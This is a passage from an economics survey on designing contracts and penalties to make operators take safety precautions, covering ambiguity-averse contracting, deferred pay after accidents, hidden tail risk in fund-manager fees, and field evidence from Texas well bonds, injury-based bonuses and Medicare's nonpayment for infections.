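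Mukerji doubts the obvious rival explanation, risk aversion, because many of these contracts were small and went to very large firms. A firm with billions of dollars in defence revenue can spread the risk of a $10 million project across many others, but it cannot spread ambiguity in the same way. If the firm knows only that each project's chance of success lies between one quarter and three quarters, it knows only that the share of successes in a large portfolio will lie in the same range.

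This argument weakens the case for risk aversion, but the theory requires contractors to be more averse to ambiguity than the government, and the procurement figures don't show that they are. The policy also depends on which costs the government covers. Reimbursing the cost of an untested safety system may be sensible. But if C includes accident losses, a cost-plus contract fully insures the operator, who then has no financial reason to prevent accidents.

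### Ambiguous volatility

In *Moral Hazard under Ambiguity*, Mastrolia and Possamaï (2018) study a principal and an agent who are unsure how volatile output is. Output moves continuously over time, and the agent's effort raises its average growth. Each side believes only that the volatility lies within some interval, and judges a contract by the worst volatility in its own interval. The best contract is linear in final output and in quadratic variation, the running total of output's squared fluctuations.

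If the two intervals do not overlap, each side is certain that the other is wrong about volatility, so payments tied to quadratic variation let them make bets that both expect to win. The principal can then bring its utility as close as it likes to the maximum, which Mastrolia and Possamaï interpret as a kind of arbitrage. Something similar could happen between a regulator and a firm with irreconcilable views about the risk of disaster. A contract might look excellent to both mainly because they disagree about that risk.

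### Contracts that are ambiguous on purpose

In *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), the principal creates the ambiguity, whereas in the models above it comes from the world. The principal announces several payment rules without settling which one will apply, and the agent judges each action by the rule that pays least for it. In practice, the ambiguity might lie in a phrase such as "due diligence". For the agent to believe that any of the rules could apply, the principal must expect the same payoff under every rule if the agent does what the principal wants.

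In one of their examples, an operator can deliver either of two results, A or B, each worth 21 to the principal. Delivering the chosen result safely costs the operator 10. Cutting corners costs 8, but 10% of the time it causes a disaster, with a loss of 200, instead of the intended result. Another safe method costs 11 and is equally likely to produce A or B.

An ordinary contract has to pay 20 for result A, because for less the operator would rather save 2 by cutting corners and accept a 10% chance of losing its pay. The principal keeps 1 and the operator nets 10. Suppose instead that the principal promises 22 for one of the results but leaves open which. An operator that aims only for A fears that the payment is for B, so its worst-case pay is zero. The method that may produce either result earns an average of 11 whichever result is paid for, which exactly covers its cost, and the principal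 keeps 10 instead of 1.

The principal gains 9, the operator loses 10, and the remaining 1 is wasted on the costlier method. Dütting and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous contracts can be "a weapon for extracting surplus from agents". But the agent does not always lose. In another of their examples, ambiguity raises the principal's payoff from 3 to 4 and the agent's from 0 to 0.2, because it makes a more productive action affordable.

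In the best ambiguous contracts, each rule pays for a single outcome, and two rules are enough if higher outcomes are always stronger evidence of costlier effort. If pay must not fall as outcomes improve, each rule becomes a bonus for passing a threshold. The principal's gain from ambiguity can be arbitrarily large, but it is zero when the agent has only two actions. Ambiguity would therefore not make the $1 billion bonus any cheaper at a plant that can only take precautions or neglect them. Dütting, Feldman and Rashti (2025), in *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts*, find that leaving out even one of the rules the principal needs can halve its payoff.

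A more serious weakness for safety is that the agent can defeat the ambiguity by randomising. Suppose the operator cuts corners and tosses a coin to decide whether to aim for A or B. It then earns an average of 9.9 whichever result the principal rewards, and nets 1.9 after costs. That is more than it would net by tossing a coin between the two safe options, which yields 1, or by using the costlier safe method, which yields nothing. The principal expects to lose 11, because the contract now encourages the behaviour that causes disasters. Dütting and colleagues prove that the principal's advantage from ambiguity always disappears when the agent can randomise over its actions.

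They also identify contracts that prevent this kind of exploitation. In these contracts, for any two possible payment rules, one pays at least as much as the other at every outcome. The agent's worst case is then the least generous rule, whatever the agent does, so adding more generous rules changes nothing. Linear contracts that pay a share of output have this property. A law that limited safety contracts to such shares would protect agents from deliberate vagueness, but when the outcome is a loss, paying a share of output requires a known largest loss.

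### Which models allow unlimited losses

Of these models, only Mastrolia and Possamaï's allows output to fall without limit. It still requires both parties to know the highest volatility they consider possible. Output moves continuously, so there are no sudden disasters. Pay that is linear in output has no floor, which rules out limited liability. The model is therefore a better fit for a portfolio that loses value gradually than for a plant that may explode.

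The other models assume a finite list of outcomes or a bounded range. This assumption is essential in Mukerji's model because the contractor's premium depends on the highest possible cost. The $667 million bonus, however, like the $1 billion one, does not depend on the size of the loss when precautions change only how often accidents happen. To set the bonus, the principal needs to know the highest accident risk the agent fears with precautions and the highest it fears without them.

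Deciding whether to offer the bonus is harder. If a worst-case principal thinks the average loss could be infinite with or without precautions, it rates both options as infinitely bad and cannot choose between them. Bewley's approach can sometimes avoid this because it compares the options under one distribution at a time. If the average loss that precautions prevent is finite under each distribution, the principal can compare that saving with the bonus.

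### How the two approaches compare

| | Robust contracts | Contracts for ambiguity-averse parties |
|---|---|---|
| Who is uncertain | The principal | The agent, or both parties |
| What defines the set of probabilities | Facts the principal knows, such as an average or a bound | What a party finds plausible |
| What the principal can count on | A minimum average payoff, if those facts are right | An expected payoff, if it has judged the agent's beliefs and attitude correctly |
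| Strength of incentives | Usually weaker as the largest loss grows | Stronger or weaker, depending on which action is more ambiguous |
| Typical contract | A share of output | A bonus, shared costs or deliberately vague terms |

A serious weakness is that the principal must rely on its judgement of the agent. Suppose the principal offers the $667 million bonus to an operator it believes to be pessimistic, but the operator uses the midpoints. Precautions then raise the operator's expected bonus by only $6.7 million, less than the $10 million they cost, so the operator neglects them. The principal still pays about $653 million a year on average.

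Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, uses robust design. The principal knows what the agent thinks each level of effort produces on average, but not how the agent thinks output is distributed around that average. In one example, output lies between 0 and 160, and the agent can produce an average of 40, 80 or 120 at a cost of 0, 8 or 20. A 30% share of output makes the highest effort the agent's best choice whatever else it believes, and guarantees the principal 84. If the middle level cost only 5, the share would have to rise to 37.5%, which would leave the principal 75. The principal would do better to give the agent all output above 80, which guarantees the principal 80 even though some agents will then choose the middle level. In general, the best contract pays the agent a linear function of output, but never less than zero. Rosenthal's model requires a known range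 of output, so it doesn't cover unlimited losses.

Whether pay should be a share of output or a bonus depends on who is pessimistic. *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts* (Dumav and Khan, 2019) shows that a share is the best contract when both the principal and the agent judge by the worst case. Both gain from higher output under a share, so they fear the same distributions. Other contracts may lead them to fear different distributions, which lowers the payoff the principal can be sure of. In the model of Lopomo and colleagues, the principal has a single distribution in mind for each action, so it doesn't need this alignment and prefers a bonus.

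When the alternatives to care are poorly understood, how much to pay can also depend on whether the principal or the agent is averse to ambiguity. In Carroll's example, a principal that fears unknown actions raises the agent's share from 4% to 20%. If instead the agent is unsure about the consequences of neglect and assumes the worst, the principal can reduce the bonus from $1 billion to $667 million.

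The value of information also differs between the two cases. If the agent judges a contract by its worst case, a regulator could save money by keeping the dangers of neglect unclear, since a study showing that the risk is exactly 2% would triple the bonus from $667 million to $2 billion. If the principal wants a guarantee against its own uncertainty, it has no reason to avoid such a study, because ruling out a possibility cannot make the worst remaining case worse.

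## Models of accidents over time and of hidden tail risk

The $1 billion bonus at the plant is so expensive partly because the principal has to offer a new one every year. Once the agent has been paid, it has nothing left to lose. If the principal holds the money back as a promise of future pay, the same $1 billion can motivate the agent year after year.

Biais and colleagues model this in continuous time. A project earns a steady profit of μ a year. Large losses of size C arrive at random, at a rate of λ a year if the agent is careful and λ + Δλ if it is careless. The principal sees every loss but not the agent's care, and bears all the losses because the agent starts with no money. Carelessness is worth B a year to the agent, for example because it can secretly keep a safety budget that the principal supplies. Profits, losses and B are all proportional to the project's size, which the principal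 can cut at any time but increase only slowly. Both sides are risk-neutral, but the agent is more impatient, with a discount rate ρ above the principal's rate r.

### What each accident must cost the agent

Let W be the agent's promised pay, meaning the present value to the agent of everything it can still expect to receive. Suppose an accident reduces W by H. Over a short time dt, carelessness gains the agent B·dt and raises its chance of losing H by Δλ·dt. The agent therefore takes care only if Δλ·H is at least B, or

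H ≥ B/Δλ.

Call this ratio b. At the plant, B is $10 million and Δλ is one percentage point, so b is $1 billion, the same as the annual bonus. But the principal now has to threaten to take away $1 billion, which is much cheaper than paying it every year.

The simplest contract of this kind gives the agent the $10 million safety budget and pays it $60 million a year until the first accident, when the principal dismisses the agent. Suppose the agent discounts the future at 5% a year. For a careful agent, whose accident rate is 1% a year, the pay is worth 60/(0.05 + 0.01), or $1 billion. A careless agent also keeps the safety budget, but its accident rate is 2% a year, so the contract is worth 70/(0.05 + 0.02), which is also $1 billion. Slightly higher pay therefore makes care the better choice. The principal spends about $70 million a year, compared with $990 million under the annual bonus.

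The drawback is that even careful agents have accidents, and dismissing the agent closes a profitable plant because nobody else in this model has the skills to run it. The best contract avoids this by promising the agent more than b, so that the agent still has something to lose after an accident.

### Why pay waits and the activity shrinks

Between accidents, promised pay grows at the rate

dW/dt = ρW + λH − current pay.

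The term ρW compensates the agent for waiting, and λH compensates it for the accidents that happen even with care.

The principal pays nothing until W, the agent's promised future pay, reaches a threshold, because it can't take back money it has already paid. A larger promise lets the project survive more accidents. But the agent is less patient than the principal, so each year of delay adds to the principal's cost, and beyond the threshold that added cost outweighs the extra protection. Once W reaches the threshold, the agent receives a steady wage that keeps W constant. If both sides were equally patient, there would be no best contract, since the principal could always gain by waiting longer.

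An accident reduces W by b for a full-sized project. This takes W below the threshold, so pay stops until W has grown back. A bigger reduction would also deter carelessness, but it would bring W closer to the level at which the principal has to shrink the project.

That point comes when an accident leaves the agent with less than b in promised pay. Because pay cannot be negative, the next accident could not cost the agent enough to deter carelessness. Halving the project halves the agent's gain from carelessness, and so halves the penalty needed to deter it. The principal therefore cuts the project to a fraction (W − b)/b of its size, the largest at which the remaining promised pay still motivates care.

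The project can expand only after the agent has built a good record, because a larger project makes carelessness more tempting. Expansion still comes before pay, because a growing project makes it cheaper to delay the agent's pay.

### A numerical path

In a worked example, a chemical works that cannot expand earns $80 million a year after paying for precautions, and an accident costs $500 million. The accident rate is 10% a year with care and 20% without, and carelessness is worth $10 million a year to the operator, so b is $100 million. The operator discounts at 6% and the principal at 5%. Solving the model's equations numerically gives a pay threshold of about $360 million. A principal that maximises its own profit starts by promising the operator about $160 million.

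| Time | Event | Promised pay after the event | Size of the works | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The operator signs the contract | $160 million | 100% | 0 |
| Year 1 | An accident, when the promise has grown to $180 million | $80 million | 80% | 0 |
| Year 12 | The promise reaches the threshold for a works of this size | $290 million | 80% | $25 million |
| Year 20 | An accident | $210 million | 80% | 0 |
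| Middle of year 24 | The promise reaches the threshold again | $290 million | 80% | $25 million |

The accident in year 1 permanently reduces the works' capacity by a fifth, and the one in year 20 costs the operator three and a half years of pay. Without accidents, pay would have begun after eight years, but even a careful operator has only a 45% chance of going eight years without an accident.

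The contract is worth about $320 million to the principal, compared with $600 million if it could observe precautions. The operator's promised pay accounts for $160 million of the difference. The remaining $120 million or so is the cost of shrinking the works and delaying pay.

If a project cannot grow, repeated accidents eventually shrink it towards nothing, however careful the agent is. Growth can outweigh this when accidents are rare and expansion is cheap. With an accident rate of 1% and an agent that discounts at 5%, being able to grow by 0.2% a year is enough.

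Biais and colleagues think their contract could help regulators. It gives a reason for rules that tie a bank's size to its capital, since capital, like promised pay, rises after good results and falls after bad ones. They add that such rules are not enough unless managers' pay also falls after large losses. Shavell found that compulsory full insurance removes the incentive for care when insurers cannot observe it. The contract suggests a way to restore that incentive, which is for an insurer or regulator to limit how much of the risky activity a firm may carry out, depending on its record.

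All of this requires the principal to keep its word for decades. Once an accident has happened, shrinking a profitable plant wastes money, so both sides would be tempted to renegotiate. The model assumes that they do not renegotiate.

### What the principal must know about losses

As with the annual bonus, the principal can set the penalty without knowing the size of the loss. It needs to know only how much the operator gains from carelessness and a lower limit on how much carelessness raises the accident rate.

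The principal does need to know C to decide whether the works should run at all. Even with care, accidents cost an average of 10% of C a year, so the works should close if C is above $800 million. C also affects how long the principal should defer the operator's pay. If C is between $775 million and $800 million, the operator's promised pay is never large enough to keep the works from shrinking after an accident.

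When losses vary in size, a risk-neutral principal can use the average loss in place of C, provided the agent can't influence the size. An upper limit on the average loss is then enough to show that the works is worth running, and the largest possible loss does not matter. But if the average is infinite, as published estimates of the tail suggest for nuclear accidents, no profit would justify running the works, because care never reduces the accident rate to zero.

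Like a fixed bonus, the contract gives the operator no reason to limit the damage. A penalty that rose with the damage would give the operator a reason, but only until the penalty equaled its promised pay.

### Paying the agent to stop

In *Golden parachutes under the threat of accidents*, Possamaï and Rossato (2024) let accidents vary randomly in size. The sizes are bounded and their distribution is known. The agent is also risk-averse, and can work to make accidents less frequent, though not smaller, and to raise the project's growth.

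In their model, a golden parachute is compensation for an agent that has stopped working. It can be a pension, paid while the project keeps running, or a lump sum that ends the contract. If accidents cannot happen, a principal more patient than the agent prefers a pension because a pension spreads the payments over time. The possibility of accidents makes a pension less attractive, because the project keeps running with nobody working to prevent them.

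If the average accident is small, the principal still prefers a pension. If it is large, the principal pays a lump sum to an agent who was promised little and ends the contract, but gives a pension to an agent who was promised more, because a lump sum would then cost too much. When both sides are equally patient, a lump sum is always at least as good as a pension. Possamaï and Rossato show which form of payment the principal would choose once the agent stops working, but they do not settle whether the best full contract includes a golden parachute.

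This choice depends on the average loss. As in Biais and colleagues' model, the largest loss matters only through its effect on that average, because the agent cannot affect how large accidents are.

### How to fake a clean record

That assumption is a serious weakness because the contract can reward the operator for making the chemical works far more dangerous. Suppose the operator finds a hidden practice that replaces the 10% annual chance of a $500 million accident with a 1% chance of a $50 billion one. The public's expected loss rises from $50 million to $500 million a year, but the operator's expected penalty falls from $10 million to $1 million, and its chance of eight years without an accident rises from 45% to 92%.

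*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how easily a fund manager can hide tail risk. Its imaginary manager, Oz, raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds, which yield 4%. He sells 111 options for $100,000 each, their expected payout. Each option pays the buyer $1 million if a stock index rises by more than a set amount, which has a 10% chance of happening. Oz puts the proceeds and the original $100 million, about $111 million in all, into government bonds.

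In nine years out of ten, Oz owes nothing and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. In the tenth, he pays out $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million. The fund's average return is about what the bonds alone would have earned, but in most years it appears to beat them by more than 11 percentage points. Oz charges 2% of the fund and 20% of any return above 4%. He has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and his expected fees over that time exceed $19 million.

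A fund manager can imitate any record of steady gains by selling options. To multiply the fund by x relative to its benchmark in a year, the manager sells options with a probability of 1 − 1/x of wiping it out. The proceeds raise the fund to x times its starting value, and it stays there if the options expire unused. The fund's chance of surviving several years is therefore 1 divided by the product of the yearly multiples.

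| Fake excess return a year | Chance of surviving 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

Foster and Young prove that if fees are never negative, an unskilled manager can earn at least as much per dollar of expected return as any skilled manager he imitates. In one example, a skilled manager beats a 5% bond yield by 10% a year for ten years and earns over $80 million in fees on a $100 million fund. An imitator who adds no value can expect to earn about $40 million.

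The comparison with safety is imperfect because Oz can sell tail risk in a market at a fair price, while a plant operator gains only what a dangerous practice saves or earns. But a judgment-proof operator may still gain from a practice whose expected harm is many times the saving.

### Deferral and clawback

A common safeguard in hedge funds is the high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. It does not stop Oz, because a fund that hides its risk in the tail grows every year until it collapses.

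Deferring the bonus is more effective, but Foster and Young find that it still leaves a large reward for imitation. Suppose the manager fakes an excess return of 10% a year and receives the 20% bonus only after ten years. The fund has a 39% chance of surviving that long, in which case the manager collects a bonus of $43.3 million. Foster and Young's 2008 working paper calls this the expected bonus, but the expected bonus is about $16.7 million after allowing for crashes. The manager also collects management fees along the way.

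A clawback makes the manager repay earlier bonuses after a crash, but a manager whose fund survives keeps everything. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, conclude that unskilled managers who imitate skilled ones can still capture a substantial share of the fees under deferral, clawbacks or penalties.

The case for deferring pay is stronger when the agent makes one decision with lasting effects. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) weighs the cost of making an impatient agent wait against the information that arrives in the meantime. An earlier version of the paper finds that a risk-neutral agent should be paid only for the best possible record, on at most two dates.

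For example, suppose a design change costs a plant's operator $100 million and permanently cuts the annual accident rate from 2% to 1%. The principal offers a single bonus if no accident happens before a set date, and the operator's discount rate is one percentage point above the principal's. In present value, the expected payment needed to make the change worthwhile to the operator is about $10.2 billion if the date is one year away, $1.2 billion at ten years and $400 million at 69 years, the cheapest date. Waiting makes an accident-free record much better evidence of a safe design, but few managers would work for a bonus due in 69 years. Spindler similarly argues that the period before executives can sell their shares must be long compared with their tenure to have much effect.

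Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, propose payment dates that depend on the manager's cumulative performance. In their model, luck can mislead investors only for a time, so a contract that waits long enough removes the incentive to gamble. Waiting is less reassuring when disasters are rare, because a hidden practice that adds a 0.1% annual chance of disaster has a 99% chance of causing none in ten years.

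Poor results can also lead an agent to take more risk. DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, in *Risking Other People's Money*, study managers who can shirk and can also raise short-term profits by risking a disaster. To prevent shirking, investors must reduce a manager's promised pay after poor results, but a manager with little pay left to lose will risk the disaster, even under the best contract. The same could happen at the chemical works after an accident, when the operator's promised pay is lowest.

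*Risking Other People's Money* proposes a large bonus for managers whose firms survive conditions that would have destroyed a firm exposed to the hidden risk. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Some Corporate Crises Require Big Executive Bonuses*, bonuses may have to be two or three times their normal size and be deferred until the company has clearly recovered. The remedy works only if investors can recognise those conditions afterwards. Even then, managers with very poor results lose their eligibility and gamble anyway.

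### Posted capital

The principal could also require the agent to put its own money at risk. Foster and Young first consider making the manager own part of the fund. This does not deter a risk-neutral imitator, because the options are a fair bet and leave the expected value of his share unchanged. A risk-averse manager would dislike the gamble, but could spread the risk by running several funds with independent bets.

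A deposit that the manager forfeits after a crash can deter imitators, but it also drives away skilled managers. Suppose fees for beating the benchmark by 10% a year for ten years come to $40 million. An imitator has a 39% chance of collecting them and a 61% chance of losing the deposit, so a deposit of about $25 million removes his expected profit. But a skilled manager could invest that $25 million himself and beat the benchmark by $40 million over the ten years, so he gains nothing by opening the fund.

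This result depends on a feature of finance that safety lacks, because a careful plant operator has no special ability to make its deposit grow. The deposit costs the operator only the difference between what the money could earn elsewhere and what the deposit account pays. If that difference is three percentage points, a $1 billion deposit costs $30 million a year, which the principal could reimburse.

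The obstacle for safety is the size of the deposit. To deter a practice that saves the operator $10 million a year and adds a one-in-10,000 annual chance of disaster, the deposit must be $100 billion. The principal doesn't know which practices the operator could adopt, but the largest possible loss limits how much harm a very unlikely disaster can do. If no loss can exceed M, a practice that adds more than $10 million a year to expected losses must raise the annual chance of an accident by more than $10 million/M. A deposit of M is then enough to deter every practice that adds more to the public's expected losses than it saves the operator. If losses have no upper bound, no finite deposit is enough to deter all such practices.

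Foster and Young recommend transparency. In the abstract of *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), they state that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their past returns, and that deferral and clawback need to be combined with disclosure of managers' positions and strategies. For a plant, this means inspecting precautions as well as counting accidents. Inspection can be gamed too, and Foster and Young warn that it is extremely hard to design risk measures that managers cannot evade with derivatives.

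## Field evidence on payments and penalties for safety

In March 2002, Texas introduced a small version of posted capital. Every oil and gas producer had to post a bond, which the state could claim if the producer went out of business and left environmental damage behind. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, uses the change to test Shavell's judgment-proof problem. If small firms had been skimping on precautions because bankruptcy would cancel their liabilities, the bond should have driven some of them out, made the rest more careful and had little effect on large firms.

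### Bonds for Texas oil wells

Four in five Texas producers earned less than about $1 million a year, while the largest earned over $2 billion. An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), finds that the small firms that produced a fifth of output accounted for 40% of well blowouts and nearly all orphan wells. An orphan well is one whose operator has disappeared without plugging it, so it may leak into groundwater. Fines had little effect on such firms. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two thirds of the penalties it imposed on oil and gas producers, most often because the firm was bankrupt.

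The bond was $2 per foot of well depth, or $6,600 for a well of average depth, and a firm with up to ten wells could choose a flat $25,000 instead. Nearly all firms bought the bond from an insurer, which would pay the state and then try to recover the money from the firm. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value a year, but could charge more than 10% to 15% if a firm was financially weak or had a poor safety record. On a $25,000 bond, a firm would pay $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%.

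Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month set by the anniversary of its first filing. Similar firms therefore had to comply at different times, which lets Boomhower separate the effect of the requirement from that of changes in the oil price. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* gives the share of firms that left the industry in each March-to-February year.

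| Firms by output | 2001 | 2002, when the bond took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Boomhower's main estimates are that an extra 5 to 7% of all firms exited, and a comparison with Louisiana, which had no such change, gives 7.5%. Exit in 2003 was lower than in any year from 1998 to 2001, so the bond may have sped up the exit of some firms that would soon have left anyway. Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut their output by about 5%.

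The environmental effects were large. The number of wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection and plugging rules fell by almost a quarter. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%. In the comparison with Louisiana, the drop was 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 97%.

The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exits. Boomhower compares the years before and after June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, but most firms did not need a bond until at least nine months later. Firms may have improved their records before insurers looked at them, but something else could have changed that summer. Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports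 that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, as Shavell's theory predicts.

### Why such a small bond worked

Boomhower estimates the damage from an orphan well at about $119,900, most of it from the risk to groundwater, and warns that the figure depends on strong assumptions. The bond for an average well was about one eighteenth of that. A bond that small could still work because plugging is a precaution that the state can check. An operator that posts cash is certain to lose it if it abandons the well and to get it back if it plugs the well, so the bond need only match the cost of plugging. One estimate put that cost at about $5,600 in Texas. An insurer that supplies the bond loses the money if the operator abandons the well, so it has a reason to turn away firms that look likely to do so.

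A regulator in this position needs an upper limit on the cost of the precaution but not on the harm. But it also avoids most of the moral hazard, because it can see whether the operator took the precaution. Blowouts are a better test of care that the regulator can't see. They can cost tens of millions of dollars, far more than any of these bonds, and the estimates for them are much less precise.

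Even those estimates were possible only because Texas has so many blowouts, with 533 on record between 1990 and early 2014. A comparison of two equally long periods needs about 47 accidents in the first to have an 80% chance of detecting that the accident rate has halved. An industry of 100 plants, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster every year, would take about 470 years to have that many.

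The bond also has to cover the cost of plugging. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho finds that bonds are less than the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 US states. The US Department of the Interior plans to cut the bond for drilling on federal land from $500,000 to $25,000, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the typical cost of plugging a single well between $20,000 and $180,000.

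A large firm with plenty of assets can also avoid the cost of plugging old wells by selling them to a firm with few assets. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman follow hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% change operators in a typical year, and wells that earn little are more likely to be sold. Five years after a sale, a well that no longer produces is 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than a comparable well that stayed with its owner. The gap is roughly 9 points between wells that large firms sell to small ones and wells that large firms keep.

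Sellers choose which wells to sell, so part of the gap may come from differences between the wells they sell and those they keep. But the pattern is what one would expect if firms sell wells to shed liability. It also shows a limitation of Shavell's model, which treats each injurer's assets as fixed. If a firm can sell a hazard to a judgment-proof buyer, its own wealth no longer guarantees that it will take care.

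### Bonuses for low injury counts

An employer that pays workers for avoiding injuries usually depends on those same workers to report them. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a $100 bonus for a year with no reported injury. Suppose extra care would lower a worker's chance of injury that year from 5% to 4%. The bonus would then pay the worker $1 on average for taking that care, but $100 for hiding an injury that has already happened.

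Workers probably feel more pressure to hide injuries when a whole team loses its reward because one member was hurt. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed thought such schemes discourage reporting, especially of minor injuries that are easy to hide.

Direct evidence on whether safety incentives affect injury reporting is scarce. GAO reviewed 26 studies published between 2001 and 2011. Six evaluated safety incentives, and two of those looked at reporting. Neither found an effect, but only one concerned bonuses for low injury rates. It surveyed nurses in two states about how often people at their workplace reported injuries, and their answers may differ from the actual rate. The other studied rewards for safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard, which give workers much less reason to hide an injury. Researchers rarely have the medical records that would reveal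 unreported injuries.

Three of the remaining studies found that injury rates fell, but they did not measure how much the incentives changed reporting, so concealment could account for some of the fall. One of the three, by Hinze, separated rewards for behaviour from rewards for low injury rates and found that injuries fell only with rewards for behaviour. Better evidence of concealment comes from a related policy, drug testing after accidents. Morantz and Mas found signs that these tests discouraged workers at a large retail chain from reporting minor injuries.

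GAO estimated that 22% of US manufacturers had a bonus for low injury rates in 2010. Customers may encourage these bonuses by asking suppliers for their injury rates. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose potential customers had asked for their rates had such a bonus, compared with 13% of the others.

The BP refinery at Texas City had a bonus of this kind when an explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 others in March 2005. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. One case cannot establish that the bonus contributed to the explosion, but it illustrates why injury counts are a poor basis for preventing disasters. A refinery can have few cuts and sprains for years while the chance of an explosion grows. The best early evidence of that risk may be workers' reports, which fear of reprisals discourages.

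The worker's incentive to hide injuries resembles the one facing Foster and Young's fund manager, whose record looks good until the fund collapses. Concealment is easier for the worker because it takes no financial skill, and it also distorts information that others use. The US workplace safety regulator chooses which sites to inspect partly by their reported injuries, so a site that hides injuries may also avoid an inspection.

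### Medicare's refusal to pay for infections

In October 2008, Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain hospital-acquired conditions that it considered preventable. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) examined the policy's effect on two of these conditions: bloodstream infections from central catheters and urinary infections from catheters. It used pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the policy did not cover, as a comparison. The data covered 398 hospitals or hospital systems from January 2006 to March 2011.

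| Infection | Covered by the policy? | Rate after the policy relative to the earlier trend | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloodstream, from central catheters | Yes | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Urinary, from catheters | Yes | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Pneumonia, from ventilators | No | 0.99 | 0.52 |

A ratio of 1 means no change, so the policy had no measurable effect. All three infections had been declining long before 2008, so a simple before-and-after comparison of rates would have made the policy look effective.

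In theory, the penalty may have been too small. A hospital lost only the extra payment, while the patient bore most of the harm. If a precaution costs $50 per patient and lowers the chance of infection from 2% to 1%, the hospital must lose at least $5,000 per infection for the precaution to pay for itself. The hospital must also take the precaution for all its patients, while Medicare withholds payment only for Medicare patients. Hospitals with many Medicare patients should therefore have responded most, but Lee and colleagues found no difference between hospitals with high and low shares of Medicare admissions.

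These hospitals were already reporting infections to a national surveillance network before the policy began, so they may have been more attentive than most and had less room to improve. The result is still good evidence that withholding a payment does not automatically make hospitals more careful, even about a common harm they know how to prevent.

Another possibility is that hospitals changed their records. Medicare relies on hospitals to state in their claims whether a patient arrived with an infection. In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati compared claims for hundreds of thousands of patients in states with strict and lax reporting rules. They estimated that up to 18.5% of the infections recorded as present on admission in the lax states had begun in the hospital (Medical Xpress, 2019). The estimate is inferred from differences between states,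 and the misreporting may not have been deliberate. Even unintentional misreporting weakens a penalty that depends on hospitals' own reports.

Misreporting can also direct the penalty at the wrong hospitals. A hospital with a high reported rate may simply be more truthful, and may even provide better care (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2016). Raising the penalty would then increase the pressure to misreport. Bastani and colleagues instead recommend detailed mandatory reporting and targeted audits, which is close to Foster and Young's advice that investors look at a manager's positions as well as the returns.

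Medicare later added penalties for hospitals that perform poorly on reported infections. *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure*, a debate between specialists, credits these penalties with driving hospitals to build strong prevention programmes and bringing infections to the attention of their boards. *Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* compares how infection rates changed in safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, and in other hospitals once the new programmes began. It finds no significant difference, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. For infections after colon surgery, the ratio between the two groups' immediate changes could be anywhere from 0.55 to 7.40.

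The COVID-19 pandemic then showed how far an outside shock can move a penalised outcome. Fakih, Bufalino and colleagues (2021), in *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) pandemic, central-line–associated bloodstream infection (CLABSI)*, found that bloodstream infections from central catheters rose by 51% in 78 US hospitals, from 0.56 to 0.85 per 1,000 days of catheter use. A fixed charge per infection would have cost these hospitals about 50% more for the same amount of catheter use. Some of the extra charge would have been a penalty for bad luck, but not necessarily all of it, because the pandemic also disrupted routine prevention. Carroll and Meng's model adds effort and the shock together as separate quantities, but in a crowded hospital the shock can make effort harder.

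### Insurers as private regulators

The bonds in Texas relied on insurers to tell safe firms from dangerous ones. Boomhower notes that where insurers cannot observe care, the requirement can still help by driving out firms that cannot afford the premium, but the remaining firms are no more careful than before. The fall in blowouts and violations probably came from both greater care and these exits. Boomhower also cites a study by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther in which leaks from underground storage tanks declined in seven states after tank owners had to buy private insurance. The data are for whole states, so it is unclear from them whether owners took more care or the worst ones closed.

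*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases on both sides of a long argument over whether insurance makes customers safer. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, audited their customers and funded safety research. Others have underpriced policies to win market share, or encouraged customers to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information. Insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' safety efforts prevent more harm than customers cause by being less careful once insured.

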